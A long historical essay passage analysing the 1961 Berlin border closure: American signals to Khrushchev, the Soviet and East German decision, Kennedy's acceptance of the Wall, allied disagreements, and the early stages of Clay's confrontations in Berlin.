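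On 24 July two officials replied with different advice. Allen Lightner, head of the US mission in West Berlin, wanted to make Soviet leaders more afraid of an uprising. He pointed out that West Germany had been discouraging refugees, and suggested that Bonn and Washington could threaten to encourage them. Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador in Moscow, thought ending the exodus was a chief Soviet aim. He wrote that Washington and Bonn both considered it "to our long-range advantage" for potential refugees to stay in East Germany, apart from the danger that pressure would build up to an explosion. He added that if the GDR closed the border by itself, it would show its own weakness, which would have many advantages for the West. He advised against giving the impression that Washington would respond with strong countermeasures.

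Thompson's cable was a secret message to Washington, and no available evidence shows that anyone in the Soviet government read it, although it is sometimes treated as the American green light. It is good evidence that a senior American could tolerate a closed border and did not want to threaten Moscow over one.

In a televised speech the following evening, 25 July, Kennedy announced a military build-up and called West Berlin "the great testing place of Western courage and will". Fred Kempe, in *A Kennedy Speech That Was Weaker Than it Sounded*, counts seventeen places where Kennedy put "West" before "Berlin" when he spoke of American commitments. Earlier presidents had usually promised to defend the freedom of the whole city. Kennedy also called West Berlin "an escape hatch for refugees", but he did not promise to keep that escape route open.

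Before the broadcast, James O'Donnell of the US Information Agency told Kennedy's speechwriter Ted Sorensen, over lunch on 24 July, that the wording would make the Soviets think they had a free hand in East Berlin. He suggested deleting "West" in most places. Sorensen replied that the speech recognised reality, and that Americans would hardly risk their lives for a million East Berliners. "This is the policy line," he said. The wording was therefore deliberate, at least on Sorensen's part. In Kempe's account, he wanted to avoid promising Americans' lives for East Berlin, which is different from intending to invite a closure.

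Khrushchev certainly learned of the speech, which was public. He met John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, in the Crimea on 26 and 27 July and told him that the Soviet Union had two divisions for every American one. His known reaction was to the military build-up, and he does not remark on the word "West" in any record cited here.

On 30 July Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, went further and said on television that closing the escape route could be a subject for negotiation. He said the West would not be giving up much, because the Russians could close it anyway "without violating any treaty", and he thought the East Germans had a right to close their borders. His remarks contradicted his government's view of Berlin's four-power status. They caused an uproar in West Germany, and Willy Brandt, the mayor of West Berlin, at first could not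 believe that Fulbright had made them.

East German and Soviet authorities very probably heard about Fulbright's remark, given the uproar. The National Security Archive's editor writes that they must have taken it as a signal. But a senator does not speak for the president, and the editor is inferring that they read the remark as a message from Kennedy.

### The conversation of 1 August

Two days after Fulbright's broadcast, Khrushchev and Ulbricht talked in Moscow for two hours and fifteen minutes. The Soviet minutes, which the Wilson Center published in English as *Notes on the Conversation of Comrade N.S. Khrushchev with Comrade W. Ulbricht* (1961), are the best available evidence of what Khrushchev expected the West to do.

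Ulbricht and Khrushchev spent much of the talk on food and money. Ulbricht reported that East Germans had been unable to buy potatoes for two months, that butter was rationed, and that his citizens had two billion marks more to spend than the goods in the shops were worth. He said he could not solve this with an open border, because he had to freeze wages and sometimes raise prices. Khrushchev was not very sympathetic and warned him that closing the border would not end his economic difficulties.

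Khrushchev had already asked Pervukhin to pass on his idea of an "iron ring" around Berlin. Soviet troops would lay the ring and East Germans would control it. They could explain it as protection against spies at a time when the West was threatening war, which Harrison takes as a reference to Kennedy's speech. So Khrushchev knew of the speech and used it partly as a pretext.

Khrushchev and Ulbricht also had to decide where the border would run. The Soviet Foreign Ministry preferred to control the outer edge of Greater Berlin, which Ulbricht attributed to its concern for the city's four-power status. Ulbricht wanted the border inside the city, and Khrushchev agreed, partly because East Germans had to be able to visit their own capital. Khrushchev also thought that if refugees reached West Berlin and could not get out, the city would become a huge camp that West Berliners would show to tourists.

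Ulbricht said he could be ready in two weeks. Khrushchev told him to act when he liked, but not to explain anything beforehand, since a warning would fill the roads to Berlin. He predicted that "if the border is closed, the Americans and West Germans will be satisfied," because Thompson had told him the exodus caused problems for the West Germans.

This is the closest thing to a direct American signal. Thompson did make a remark to Khrushchev, and it agreed with what Thompson was writing to Washington. But by Khrushchev's own account, Thompson said only that the refugees were a problem for West Germany. Khrushchev himself inferred that the United States would accept a closed border. The minutes don't record when Thompson made the remark.

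He also told Ulbricht that he had read original Western secret service reports that advised East Germans against an uprising because the West could not help and Soviet tanks would crush it. He was not sure whether to believe them, although they were close to what the State Department had written to Bonn on 22 July. He said he knew from secret documents that the Western powers would make new proposals after the West German elections in September, so he expected them to be bargaining a few weeks after the border closed.

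Khrushchev told Ulbricht that the closure had to come before the peace treaty, and that it would be "a means of pressure" as well as a way to reduce the exodus. He did not present it as the end of the crisis. A Western government that hoped a closed border would calm him down was guessing, because he had not yet decided to ease off.

### Whose decision it was

*Ulbricht and the Concrete 'Rose'* (Harrison, 1993) drew on newly opened archives to argue that "the tail wagged the dog far more than the West realized". The GDR depended on Soviet soldiers and money, but Khrushchev could not risk losing it. It was the Soviet Union's forward position against NATO, and he believed that if communism failed there, people would blame the Soviet system. Ulbricht could therefore use his own weakness as a threat. The longer the exodus continued, the more the Soviet Union stood to lose by refusing his demands.

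Nine years of requests and refusals support her, as do Khrushchev's letter of October 1960 and Pervukhin's warning in May. Khrushchev later told Hans Kroll, the West German ambassador in Moscow, that he had ordered the Wall because of Ulbricht's "pressing wish".

The historians Gerhard Wettig and Manfred Wilke put more weight on the Soviet role. Wilke, writing for Berghahn Books, relies on Anatoli Mereshko, a Soviet officer in Germany whose commander ordered him to mark the exact sector border on a map. The minutes of 1 August also support their view, because the "iron ring" was Khrushchev's idea and he speaks like the person in charge. He had also rejected the air proposals, and the Soviet command directed the military planning from mid-July.

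Some of the witnesses had reasons to blame the other side. Wiegrefe points out in *Who Ordered the Construction of the Berlin Wall?* that after German reunification, former Soviet diplomats said Ulbricht had demanded the Wall, while former East German party leaders said Khrushchev had ordered it. The East Germans had a practical interest in blaming Khrushchev, since some of them were on trial over deaths at the border. Kvitsinsky, the source for the meeting at Ulbricht's country house and for the date of 6 July, was one of the Soviet diplomats. Harrison's case is stronger where it rests on letters and cables from 1960 and 1961.

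Mereshko recalled that Ulbricht had asked many times to close the border, that Khrushchev had long been unwilling, and that the East German preparations were already well under way. This suggests that the initiative was not all Khrushchev's. Harrison is right that Ulbricht pushed the closure onto the agenda and made it hard to refuse. But Ulbricht had also wanted a separate peace treaty and control of Western traffic, and Khrushchev gave him neither. Harrison, in *Senior CWIHP Scholar Hope Harrison Publishes Op-Ed*, describes the Wall as partly Khrushchev's effort "to wall in Ulbricht". Ulbricht had the most influence over whether the border closed, but Khrushchev had the most influence over how far the operation went, which mattered more for the risk of war.

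### What Moscow had to go on

Two more American statements appear in most accounts of the signals. Kempe, writing for the Atlantic Council, reports that in the week before the closure Kennedy told his adviser Walt Rostow that Khrushchev was losing East Germany and would have to stop the refugees. Kennedy added, "Perhaps a wall. And we won't be able to prevent it." In Paris on 9 August, Rusk listed the vital interests and distinguished them from interests that were "important but not worth risking" an armed conflict. He hoped that the Soviets would leave the vital ones alone and negotiate about the rest. Both conversations were private and took place after Khrushchev and Ulbricht had fixed the date.

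| American statement | Date in 1961 | Did Moscow receive it? | Stage of Soviet planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy in Vienna on troops and access | 4 June | Yes, in person | About a month before approval |
| Thompson's cable | 24 July | No evidence; Khrushchev cited a separate remark by Thompson | After approval |
| Kennedy's television speech | 25 July | Yes | After approval, before the date was set |
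| Fulbright on television | 30 July | Very probably; he does not come up in the minutes of 1 August | After approval, before the date was set |
| Kennedy to Rostow | Week before 13 August | No evidence | After the date was set |
| Rusk in Paris | 9 August | No evidence | After the date was set |

Ulbricht had asked for a closed border nine years before Kennedy's television speech, his police had a plan for it by the mid-1950s, and Khrushchev agreed to it about three weeks before the speech. Khrushchev was therefore not simply acting on permission Kennedy gave on television, and Kempe's claim that Kennedy had in many respects "written the script" is too strong. Uhl and Wagner allow that the speech may have brought the date of the closure forward.

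Kempe's account is better supported on the limits of the operation. Kennedy deliberately told Khrushchev in Vienna what he would fight for and repeated it publicly on 25 July, and Moscow received the message. The American view that a closed border might be tolerable, or even useful, was mostly private, though it happened to suit Soviet plans. Nobody in Kennedy's government is known to have told Khrushchev that Washington would accept the closure. He inferred it from the only evidence he had, which was hints, intelligence reports and the absence of any threat.

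Soviet commanders did not rely on this inference and prepared for war, although Khrushchev apparently did not expect one. On 25 July Marshal Andrei Grechko, who commanded the Warsaw Pact's forces, demanded large reserves from the GDR, including 135,000 tonnes of fuel and lubricants, and a list of hospitals that could provide 35,000 beds for the wounded. Before the closure, Soviet troops took up positions along the motorway between West Germany and Berlin in case American forces tried to break through. On 16 July Soviet rocket troops had test-fired two intercontinental missiles within 24 hours, partly for Washington to see.

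Khrushchev's final instructions show that he had a fairly accurate idea of where the Western limit lay. On 3 August, he and Ulbricht chose the night of 12 to 13 August for closing the border. Ulbricht's handwritten notes of what Khrushchev told him that day record that East Germans would need special permission to enter West Berlin, but that the rules at the Berlin borders for the four powers' diplomats and soldiers would not change.

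### The last ten days

The Warsaw Pact leaders met in Moscow from 3 to 5 August. On the first morning, the Soviet party leadership approved the texts they were to adopt, which left them little to decide. On the flight from Berlin, Pervukhin told Kvitsinsky that the whole alliance had to back the closure publicly, because West Germany and its allies might intervene if it looked like the GDR's plan alone. The other Warsaw Pact members were less willing to pay for it. When they argued about economic aid to the GDR in case West Germany stopped trading with it, Khrushchev ended the discussion by announcing that all of them would help.

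From 7 August, the East German border police made some 400 lorry journeys to bring 18,200 concrete posts and 150 tonnes of barbed wire from the West German border to places near Berlin. The lorries took roundabout routes to avoid attention. On 10 August Ulbricht said in a speech that he and his allies had agreed it was time to say "so far and no further", a hint that American officials recognised only later. The next day the East German parliament authorised measures against "trade in human beings", the government's name for Western recruitment of its citizens. The text did not mention closing a border.

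At about four in the afternoon on 12 August, Ulbricht signed the orders and put Honecker in charge. He then entertained his ministers at his country house with coffee, a walk and music. He had told Pervukhin that he was sure the ministers would agree, but would not let them leave until the operation was over. Late that evening he read them the decision and they approved it. Werner Eberlein, Ulbricht's interpreter, remembered that when the guests drove home towards midnight, the road to Berlin was already full of Soviet tanks.

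## Kennedy's acceptance of the Wall, 13 August to September 1961

At midnight on Saturday, 12 August, three siren blasts woke the East German border police. An hour later, armed men were stringing barbed wire between sawhorses and concrete posts through the centre of Berlin. Others cut the subway and tram lines between the two halves of the city, according to *Book Review*, Norman Birnbaum's Columbia Magazine piece on Kempe's history of the crisis. The planners had chosen early Sunday because Berliners would be asleep or busy with weekend plans.

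The barrier began as wire because Khrushchev wanted to build in stages. A permanent barrier was to follow only after the Soviet and East German governments had seen how the West reacted, according to Steury's *Bitter Measures*, which draws on CIA records. Khrushchev also told Ulbricht to build on the border "and not one millimeter further". Workers began putting up concrete within five days according to Steury, or after six according to O'Brien's *President Kennedy and the Berlin Wall*. Egon Bahr, then Willy Brandt's press secretary, said nearly forty years later that the East started on the Wall itself once three days had passed without a tough Western response. Nobody knows what Khrushchev would have ordered if the West had responded more forcefully.

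Soviet troops stayed back from the sector border. The US mission in West Berlin reported them on the edge of the city and interpreted the deployment as a "show of strength" to deter East Berliners from rebelling as they had in 1953. No revolt came, and CIA's *The President's Intelligence Checklist 16 August 1961* (1961) described the population as generally cowed, although party officials in the district of Schwerin were trying to overcome "softness" in some border guards. A few people still escaped through canals and fields.

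On 13 August the East German police did not interfere with Western observers moving around the city, and Steury reports that the GDR's decrees that morning made clear that Western treaty rights still stood. Two days later the GDR began to require permits from West Berliners and West Germans who wanted to enter East Berlin, but the road, rail and air routes between West Germany and West Berlin stayed open.

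### Why there was nothing on the list to defend

Kennedy's government had said in July that it would fight for the Western garrisons' presence in West Berlin, their supply routes, and the security and viability of West Berlin. The closure left the garrisons in place and their supply routes open, and no East German soldier had entered West Berlin.

To resist, the Western powers would therefore have had to cross the sector border and start the fighting themselves. Khrushchev's threatened treaty would have forced a similar choice on them at the checkpoints on the road to Berlin, but there they would have been fighting to supply their own troops. Crossing the sector border would have meant fighting for the right to move freely throughout the city, which they claimed in law but had left off the list. Even Brandt, who was angrier than anyone in Washington, admitted to Kennedy that the existing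 guarantees covered only West Berlin.

The closure could still damage West Berlin's viability, because the city depended on people wanting to live and invest there. Edward Murrow, the former broadcaster who ran the US Information Agency, was in the city that weekend. On 16 August he cabled that Berliners might take "themselves, their bank accounts and movable assets" somewhere else. The State Department's Office of the Historian published his telegram in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume XIV, Berlin Crisis, 1961-1962*. Kennedy did very little about the barrier in the following week, and almost everything he did was an attempt to keep people and investment in West Berlin.

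### The first three days in Washington

The first reports reached Washington by four in the morning. Kennedy was staying at his family's house on Cape Cod and was out on a boat when a messenger brought him the news. He probably heard before half past twelve, because Rusk consulted him before issuing a statement at that time, although the National Security Archive repeats an account that he heard at about one in the afternoon.

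Rusk condemned the closure as a violation of Berlin's four-power status and promised a vigorous protest, but he also said that the measures were not aimed at "the allied position in West Berlin or access thereto". Before 13 August Khrushchev had been guessing that the Americans would tolerate a closed border, and Rusk's public statement gave him good reason to think he was right.

The Western powers were slow to protest. Their three commandants in Berlin had agreed on a press statement, but after a telephone call from Washington they replaced it with an announcement that they had informed their governments. They delivered a formal protest to the Soviet commandant on 15 August, and their governments protested in Moscow on 17 August. Franz Amrehn, Brandt's deputy, pointed out to the commandants that far less important incidents had led to same-day protests.

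On 14 August McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent Kennedy a memorandum about reprisals. The State Department wanted to stop issuing the temporary travel documents that East Germans needed to visit Allied countries. Bundy doubted that "little actions in reprisal against this big one" made sense, especially when the punishment had nothing to do with the crime. He also passed on three conclusions about the border closure, which he attributed to the columnist Joseph Alsop and the diplomat George Kennan: the communists had always had the power to do it, they were bound to do it sooner or later, and it was as well that they had done it early and on their own responsibility. O'Brien presents these conclusions as Bundy's own. The same day, Kennedy wrote to Rusk that the closure was "a very good propaganda stick" and asked how far they should push it.

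The Berlin Steering Group, a committee of cabinet members and senior officials, met on the morning of 15 August without Kennedy. Bundy's minutes, published by the Office of the Historian, are the clearest record of the decision not to resist. Rusk said that shooting and non-shooting issues had to be kept separate, and the group agreed that the border closing was "not a shooting issue". In the minutes, that phrase is the view of the whole group, though writers often attribute it to Rusk. Rusk called the closure a most serious matter but said that "in realistic terms it would make a Berlin settlement easier".

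The group then considered possible reprisals and rejected nearly all of them. Boycotting the Leipzig trade fair was too trivial. Serious economic measures might start a series of challenges and responses that ended with the East cutting access to West Berlin, the interest the United States most wanted to protect. Because the fence looked permanent, any temporary punishment would have to be lifted while the fence still stood, which would be embarrassing. Sending more troops to West Berlin had substantial support, although Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, objected to using soldiers for a gesture.

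The allies took some of the small steps anyway. By 21 August the Americans were backing a NATO boycott of the Leipzig fair and had accepted a British plan to refuse travel documents to certain categories of East Germans. The allies agreed to describe the plan as a way to reduce tension by keeping out propagandists, rather than a countermeasure.

### The warning Kennedy thought he should have had

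When the news came, Kennedy reportedly asked, "How come we didn't know anything about this?" On 17 August he told the Steering Group that someone should have foreseen the move and that planners should prepare for such contingencies.

American intelligence had foreseen that the border might be closed, but had not predicted the date. The CIA's Office of Current Intelligence warned in November 1957 that the Soviets might seal the sector border, and in May 1959 that the East Germans might restrict traffic across it. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA, learned of the operation four days ahead but could not reach his handlers in time, according to Steury. On 10 August the Office of Current Intelligence reported that the GDR was considering "harsher measures", but that report probably went only to middle-ranking officials. The Berlin mission's despatch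 of 7 August on the refugees travelled by diplomatic pouch and reached the State Department's Berlin desk on 14 August, the day after the border closed.

Kennedy asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate. Its report, which reached the intelligence agencies early in 1962, found that they had collected signs of drastic action but had not given policymakers "adequate and timely appraisals" of them. The signs had got lost in the mass of reports. The board considered Ulbricht's public speech of 10 August the best indicator. Outsiders could not easily check the board's findings because, as the National Security Archive complained, the CIA was still refusing in 2011 to release the daily summaries Kennedy received between 10 and 14 August.

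An earlier warning would probably not have changed the main decision. Officials had discussed a closed border in July, and Kennedy had predicted a wall, but they had not agreed with the allies on how to respond the morning after a closure. The delay in protesting caused much of the damage in West Berlin, and with a few days' notice they could at least have had a protest ready.

### Brandt's letter and Kennedy's answer

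On 16 August Brandt gave the US mission a personal letter to Kennedy, which German History in Documents and Images dates 15 August. He called the closure the most serious encroachment on Berlin since the blockade. By "acquiescing" in the new restrictions, he wrote, the Western powers had acknowledged an illegal East German sovereignty over East Berlin. "Acquiescing" comes from the mission's informal translation, and Rusk later used the word about American policy in a telegram of 26 October. Brandt feared that the Soviet Union had achieved half of its free city plan. He wrote that if it achieved the rest, West Berlin would become "like a ghetto", and people would start fleeing from the city instead of to it.

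He asked the Western powers to proclaim a three-power status for West Berlin while still demanding a return to four-power responsibility for the whole city. He also asked them to guarantee that they would stay until Germany was reunited, if necessary with a plebiscite to support them, and to take the matter to the United Nations. He would welcome a larger American garrison. He did not ask anyone to remove the wire, and he wrote that he expected no significant material change from his proposals.

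Kennedy was furious. Kempe describes him waving the letter at his press secretary and saying that he did not trust Brandt, who was running against Adenauer in the September election and wanted to drag him into the campaign. Kempe says that Brandt revealed the letter's contents that day to a rally of more than 250,000 West Berliners. Brandt told Vice President Lyndon Johnson a few days later that he regretted its publication in West Germany and was not responsible for it. The public mood was on Brandt's side. *Bild-Zeitung*, West Germany's most widely read newspaper, covered half its front page with a headline that the West was doing nothing.

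Kennedy's reply to Brandt of 18 August is the frankest statement of his policy. He began from Brandt's concession that no available step would change the situation materially. Kennedy wrote that because the closure was a confession of failure, it evidently represented "a basic Soviet decision which only war could reverse", and that neither Brandt, nor the Americans, nor any of their allies had ever supposed they should go to war over it. He thought most of the proposed countermeasures, including most of Brandt's, were "mere trifles" compared with what had happened.

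Kennedy had good reason to turn down the three-power status. Western objections to the border closing rested on four-power rights in the whole city, and a separate status for the western half would have weakened them. He would not fight for these rights, but he did not want to sign them away because he might need them later. He supported the idea of a plebiscite, put off taking the matter to the United Nations (Rusk had told him that too few African and Asian governments would vote with the West), and agreed to send more troops.

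### Bonn, London and Paris

Adenauer's government wanted a stronger response than Washington did, but mainly an economic one. His foreign minister, Heinrich von Brentano, told the Western ambassadors on 14 August that further restrictions would follow quickly unless the West reacted promptly and vigorously. He asked for the widest possible ban on East German travel. Adenauer told Johnson on 19 August that he now strongly supported economic sanctions and wanted experts to review them urgently. He was also ready to lengthen military service, but would announce it only after the West German election.

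The British were the most cautious. At a meeting of the four governments on 15 August, their representative opposed the travel ban, arguing that it could not succeed and would have to be permanent. He said that nobody had interfered with Western access and that the real aim was an arrangement to secure the freedom of West Berlin. London preferred to look for an opening for talks and was reluctant to send troops. *Britain and the Berlin Crisis*, a collection of Foreign Office documents, lists a telegram of 18 August reporting American disappointment that Britain would send nothing beyond armoured vehicles. The next day, the British ambassador in Moscow urged Western governments to show restraint.

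France opposed negotiating but was also cautious about reprisals, and its representatives warned that economic measures might lead to another blockade. When Kennedy decided to offer talks, de Gaulle wrote to him on 26 August that negotiating now would look like "a sort of notice of our surrender" (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). Kennedy had already told Rusk in a memorandum of 21 August that the allies must "come along or stay behind", and that the United States need not insist on its occupation rights if it could design other strong guarantees for West Berlin. On 3 September Rusk instructed Thompson to find out whether Gromyko was willing to discuss negotiations.

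So the Western governments disagreed about travel papers, sanctions, troops and talks. None of them proposed to force the border open again.

### Troops, Johnson and Clay

Kennedy chaired the Steering Group on 17 August and decided to send one battle group of 1,500 to 1,800 men. David Murphy, a CIA officer who had served in Berlin, attended to advise on morale. He wrote in 1989 that Kennedy had cautioned him at the start that "our writ does not run in East Berlin". Murphy explained that Berliners still thought of their home as one city. The closure and the West's inaction had made many of them fear that the Allies meant to leave.

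The generals saw little military value in the plan. Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that 12,000 or 13,000 men in Berlin could do little more than the 10,000 or 11,000 already there. He worried that West Berliners would take such a large reinforcement as a sign that the Americans meant to restore the old border by force. He suggested sending an engineer company and some armoured carriers that the garrison already needed, and keeping Johnson in reserve for a worse crisis. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Lyman Lemnitzer, agreed that the reasons for the reinforcement were "political, psychological" and not military.

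The battle group drove to Berlin along the autobahn through East Germany and arrived on 20 August, while Johnson was in the city. Kennedy asked for reports on every detail of the convoy's progress. It was the first large test of Western access since the border closed, and the East Germans let it through without a word. The West German ambassador in Washington called their silence "very significant". Letting the convoy through is better evidence of Moscow's intentions than any statement from the previous week, because the convoy added to the garrisons Khrushchev had been trying to remove.

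Johnson brought Kennedy's letter and was accompanied by General Lucius Clay, a hero in the city who had been military governor during the blockade. Johnson reported that Brandt was "chastened" but still convinced that his own letter had moved American policy "off dead center". Brandt gave himself too much credit, since officials were already discussing both a reinforcement and a visit by Johnson on 15 August, the day before Brandt's letter arrived, as notes of a working-level meeting in the Office of the Historian's documents show.

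The visit lifted morale, but by 31 August the CIA was reporting that East German threats against air traffic had weakened its effect. Kennedy also wanted someone in the city whom Berliners trusted. He considered making Clay the military commander there, but McNamara and Lemnitzer warned that this would confuse the chain of command and recommended a diplomatic post. Clay became Kennedy's special representative in Berlin, according to the Office of the Historian's *August–September 1961*.

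### "A hell of a lot better than a war"

Kennedy's best-known comment on the Wall comes from Kenneth O'Donnell, his appointments secretary and friend, in *Johnny, we hardly knew ye* (O'Donnell and Powers, 1972), a memoir published eleven years after the event. The comment does not appear in any of the official papers from that month. The journalist Joe McCarthy co-wrote the memoir, according to the JFK Library's *Johnny, I Hardly Knew Ye (Irish Folk Song)*.

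In O'Brien's full version, Kennedy privately asked his aides why Khrushchev would put up a wall if he really intended to seize West Berlin, since he would not need one if he occupied the whole city. Kennedy concluded that the wall was Khrushchev's way out of his predicament. He didn't think much of it as a solution, but said that "a Wall is a hell of a lot better than a war". Other versions leave out the private setting. The Week's *Today in history*, for example, reports that Kennedy criticised the construction "but said" the line, as though he had said both in public.

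This is fairly weak evidence for the exact words, because O'Donnell was a loyal friend, and by 1972 Kennedy was dead and everyone knew that the Wall had not led to war. The record of what Kennedy said on 13 August is also sparse. The State Department's editors found little documentation of that day's telephone calls and referred readers to two books based on interviews.

The evidence for the sentiment is much better. Kennedy wrote to Brandt that only war could reverse the closure and that nobody had ever supposed they should go to war over it, which is nearly the same thought in official language. The first half of the passage fits the record less well. If Kennedy had concluded that Khrushchev was looking for a way out, he did not rely on it. On 17 August he stressed the need to stop any attempt by "civilians" from the East to seize key points in West Berlin. McNamara also suggested that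 Khrushchev might be speeding up his schedule, and those at the meeting agreed to have forces ready for Europe by 15 November instead of 1 January. O'Donnell may have remembered a real remark and made Kennedy sound surer than he was.

### Could the West have torn it down?

The best argument for acting at once is based on the first few days, when the barrier was mostly wire and Allied soldiers could have removed a stretch of it in minutes. Khrushchev chose to wait for the Western reaction before building in concrete, which suggests that he had not ruled out trouble.

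The wire stood on the eastern side of the sector boundary, so to keep a gap open, Allied troops would have had to stay in the Soviet sector, facing East German police backed by Soviet divisions. O'Brien quotes Kennedy as saying that he could have sent tanks to knock the Wall down, and then asking what would happen when the other side built another a hundred yards back: "We knock that down, then we go to war?"

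The barrier was also only one way to stop refugees. Police could turn people back in the streets of East Berlin, at railway stations or on the outer edge of the city, where the Soviet Foreign Ministry had originally wanted the controls. To restore free movement, the Western powers would have had to stop the GDR from policing its own side, which they could not have done without taking control of East Berlin.

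O'Brien says some people at the time demanded that the Wall be demolished, but he does not name them. Murrow, who had spent days talking to Brandt and the city's editors, reported that no one there wanted "large violent action, merely some action".

### Weakness or prudence

Columbia Magazine quotes Kempe's charge that Kennedy had consistently told Khrushchev he could do what he liked on territory he controlled, so long as he left West Berlin and Allied access alone. Kempe regards Kennedy's acceptance of the Wall as weakness rather than strategy. He agrees with Clay that Khrushchev would have backed down if Kennedy had challenged him, and thinks Kennedy's failure to do so encouraged Khrushchev later in Cuba.

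W. R. Smyser, by contrast, took the subtitle of his 2009 book, *Kennedy and the Berlin Wall*, from Kennedy's remark that a wall was better than a war, which is essentially the case for Kennedy. Birnbaum makes that case at more length in his review. He replies to Kempe that no evidence shows Khrushchev would have backed down over demolition of the Wall in 1961, and that by defending West Berlin Kennedy was defending a Cold War border.

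Birnbaum is right about the evidence, although a lack of evidence does not prove that Khrushchev would have fought. The difference in stakes is a stronger reply to Kempe. Khrushchev believed he might lose East Germany, and his commanders had prepared for fighting when they planned the closure. Kennedy would have risked nuclear war for a right of circulation that none of his allies would fight for. If Khrushchev had called his bluff, Kennedy would have had to withdraw publicly from East Berlin, making his promise to defend West Berlin less believable.

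Kempe has a better case about how Kennedy handled the first few days. Kennedy could have protested on the Sunday and visited or written to the city himself without risking anything. On 15 August the American government's interdepartmental coordinating group on Berlin agreed that more than a protest was needed, to support morale and to stop Moscow from concluding that the West was weak. The troops took five more days to arrive. Lawrence Freedman, whom O'Brien quotes, thinks that Kennedy wrote off East Berlin "almost casually". In August Brandt was angrier about that carelessness than about the decision not to fight.

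### The next slice

Officials at the US mission in Berlin disagreed with Rusk's view that the closure would make a settlement easier. In a telegram of 16 August they compared it to "a big slice of salami" that the East had swallowed without hindrance, and predicted that the East would soon take more. They wanted countermeasures that went further than the offence, to deter the next one. West Germany had cancelled its trade agreement with the East when the GDR restricted travel in September 1960, and the mission believed this had held back further encroachment for about a year.

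Penkovsky supported their view in September, reporting that Soviet leaders regarded the Wall as a "first pill" for Kennedy and the peace treaty as the second. CIA analysts were sceptical. Officials in Washington who were ready to make large concessions did not expect the situation to last either. An internal memorandum of 22 August, *Thoughts on Berlin*, argued that West Berlin's freedom was the only one of America's past aims in Germany still worth the risk, and that Washington could offer the GDR some form of recognition in exchange for guarantees. It considered a sealed border and a threatened treaty unlikely to remain stable for long without any agreement between the two sides.

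The East seemed to encroach further on 23 August. The GDR cut the number of crossing points for West Berliners and West Germans and left the Western Allies only one, at Friedrichstrasse, later known as Checkpoint Charlie. The same day, the Soviet government complained that the West was using the air corridors to fly extremists into Berlin. Washington answered this threat to the air routes by warning of "the most serious consequences", Steury reports, and Moscow did not carry out the threat.

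Washington treated the crossing points differently. On 24 August, Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, argued that the restriction on crossing points was the first openly aimed at the occupying powers and had nothing to do with refugees. If the West accepted it, he did not see how it could resist similar restrictions on the autobahn. He proposed that the Western commandants tell their Soviet counterpart they were coming to see him, go to a different crossing point, and be ready to use force if anyone stopped them.

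Kennedy's government did not adopt the plan. On 25 August Lemnitzer sent Norstad orders that Bundy had helped revise, and the Office of the Historian prints them in full. Under these orders, access from West Germany to West Berlin was worth fighting for, while access to East Berlin was important but not vital, and for practical purposes one open crossing was enough. American soldiers could clear light obstacles by hand. If East German police delayed a vehicle, its occupants were to ask for a Soviet officer, and if he did not come they could try to edge forward. If they could not get through without running people over or starting a fight, they were to turn back and ask for instructions.

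## The tank standoff at Checkpoint Charlie, October 1961

Under the orders of 25 August, Americans stopped by East German police at Friedrichstrasse had to turn back if they could not get through without a fight. In October Lucius Clay, Kennedy's special representative in West Berlin, began sending armed soldiers to escort stopped officials across. By the evening of 27 October, American and Soviet tanks were facing each other at the crossing, Checkpoint Charlie.

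### Whose police could ask for papers

Since 1945, American, British and French officials had driven into the Soviet sector without showing identification. They could do so even in civilian clothes, as long as their car had official licence plates. Trauschweizer (2006), in *Tanks at Checkpoint Charlie*, points out that this was an established procedure, not an explicit agreement.

East German police now controlled the eastern side of Friedrichstrasse, the one crossing left to the Allies. Handing them a passport would concede that the GDR could decide who got through, as would Khrushchev's plan for the road checkpoints. In a telegram published by the Office of the Historian, officials at the US mission also warned that East German checks inside the city would set a precedent for checks on the autobahn to West Berlin.

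Major General Albert Watson, the US commandant in Berlin, argued about this with his Soviet counterpart, Colonel Solovyev, on 25 October. The Soviet Defence Ministry's *Bericht des sowjetischen Verteidigungsministeriums an das KPdSU-Zentralkomitee* (1961), a secret report to the party leadership, contains minutes of their meeting. Solovyev said that Americans in uniform could cross freely, but those in civilian clothes had to show papers so that the police could tell whether they belonged to the American staff. He added that Soviet civilians who worked in West Berlin, at Spandau prison for example, already showed their papers to the West Berlin police, and that he had never protested.

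Watson replied that everyone in a car with American plates should pass, whatever they were wearing. He offered to have Americans show their papers without question if the Soviet Union posted its own guard at Friedrichstrasse until the two sides settled the matter. Solovyev refused, saying that the rules on identification were entirely the GDR's business. So the Americans objected only to identifying themselves to East Germans.

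Solovyev's comparison with Spandau was not quite fair. The Soviet Union wanted West Berlin to be a separate political unit, so it gave up nothing when its citizens dealt with the West Berlin police. But British officials in civilian clothes already showed their papers to the East German police, which weakened the American position, though Solovyev did not mention it. Officials in Berlin had recommended some time earlier that Americans do the same, and Washington had not decided. Norstad complained to Kennedy in November that the delay had brought them close to using force for "a practice with which no one was really in sympathy".

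### What Clay was trying to do

Clay arrived in Berlin on 19 September with an ill-defined job. Kennedy's letter of appointment made him the senior American official in the city and let him write directly to Kennedy and Rusk, but it left the military chain of command unchanged. Clay later recalled Kennedy telling him that the State Department had objected to a paragraph giving Clay complete responsibility for decisions in Berlin. Trauschweizer found no other record of that conversation.

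Clay believed the Soviet leaders did not want a war over Berlin, and that war would become more likely if the West kept giving up its rights a little at a time. He wanted to make Soviet officers take control of the border in public, to show that the GDR's sovereignty was a fiction. W. R. Smyser, Clay's aide at the time, who later wrote about the crisis, thought Clay had to make it "unpredictable and potentially dangerous enough" for Khrushchev to restrain Ulbricht.

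Clay started with Steinstücken, a village of 190 people that belonged to the American sector but lay entirely inside East German territory. Seven East Germans had taken refuge there and could not get out. On 21 September Clay flew in by helicopter. The next day he returned with military policemen, three of whom stayed in the village, and helicopters took the refugees to West Berlin. A week earlier Kennedy had approved a policy that allowed a helicopter patrol, and Norstad had approved the flights. But General Bruce Clarke, who commanded the US Army in Europe, had heard nothing beforehand. He told Clay to leave his men alone and ordered Watson to clear any further action with army headquarters in Heidelberg.

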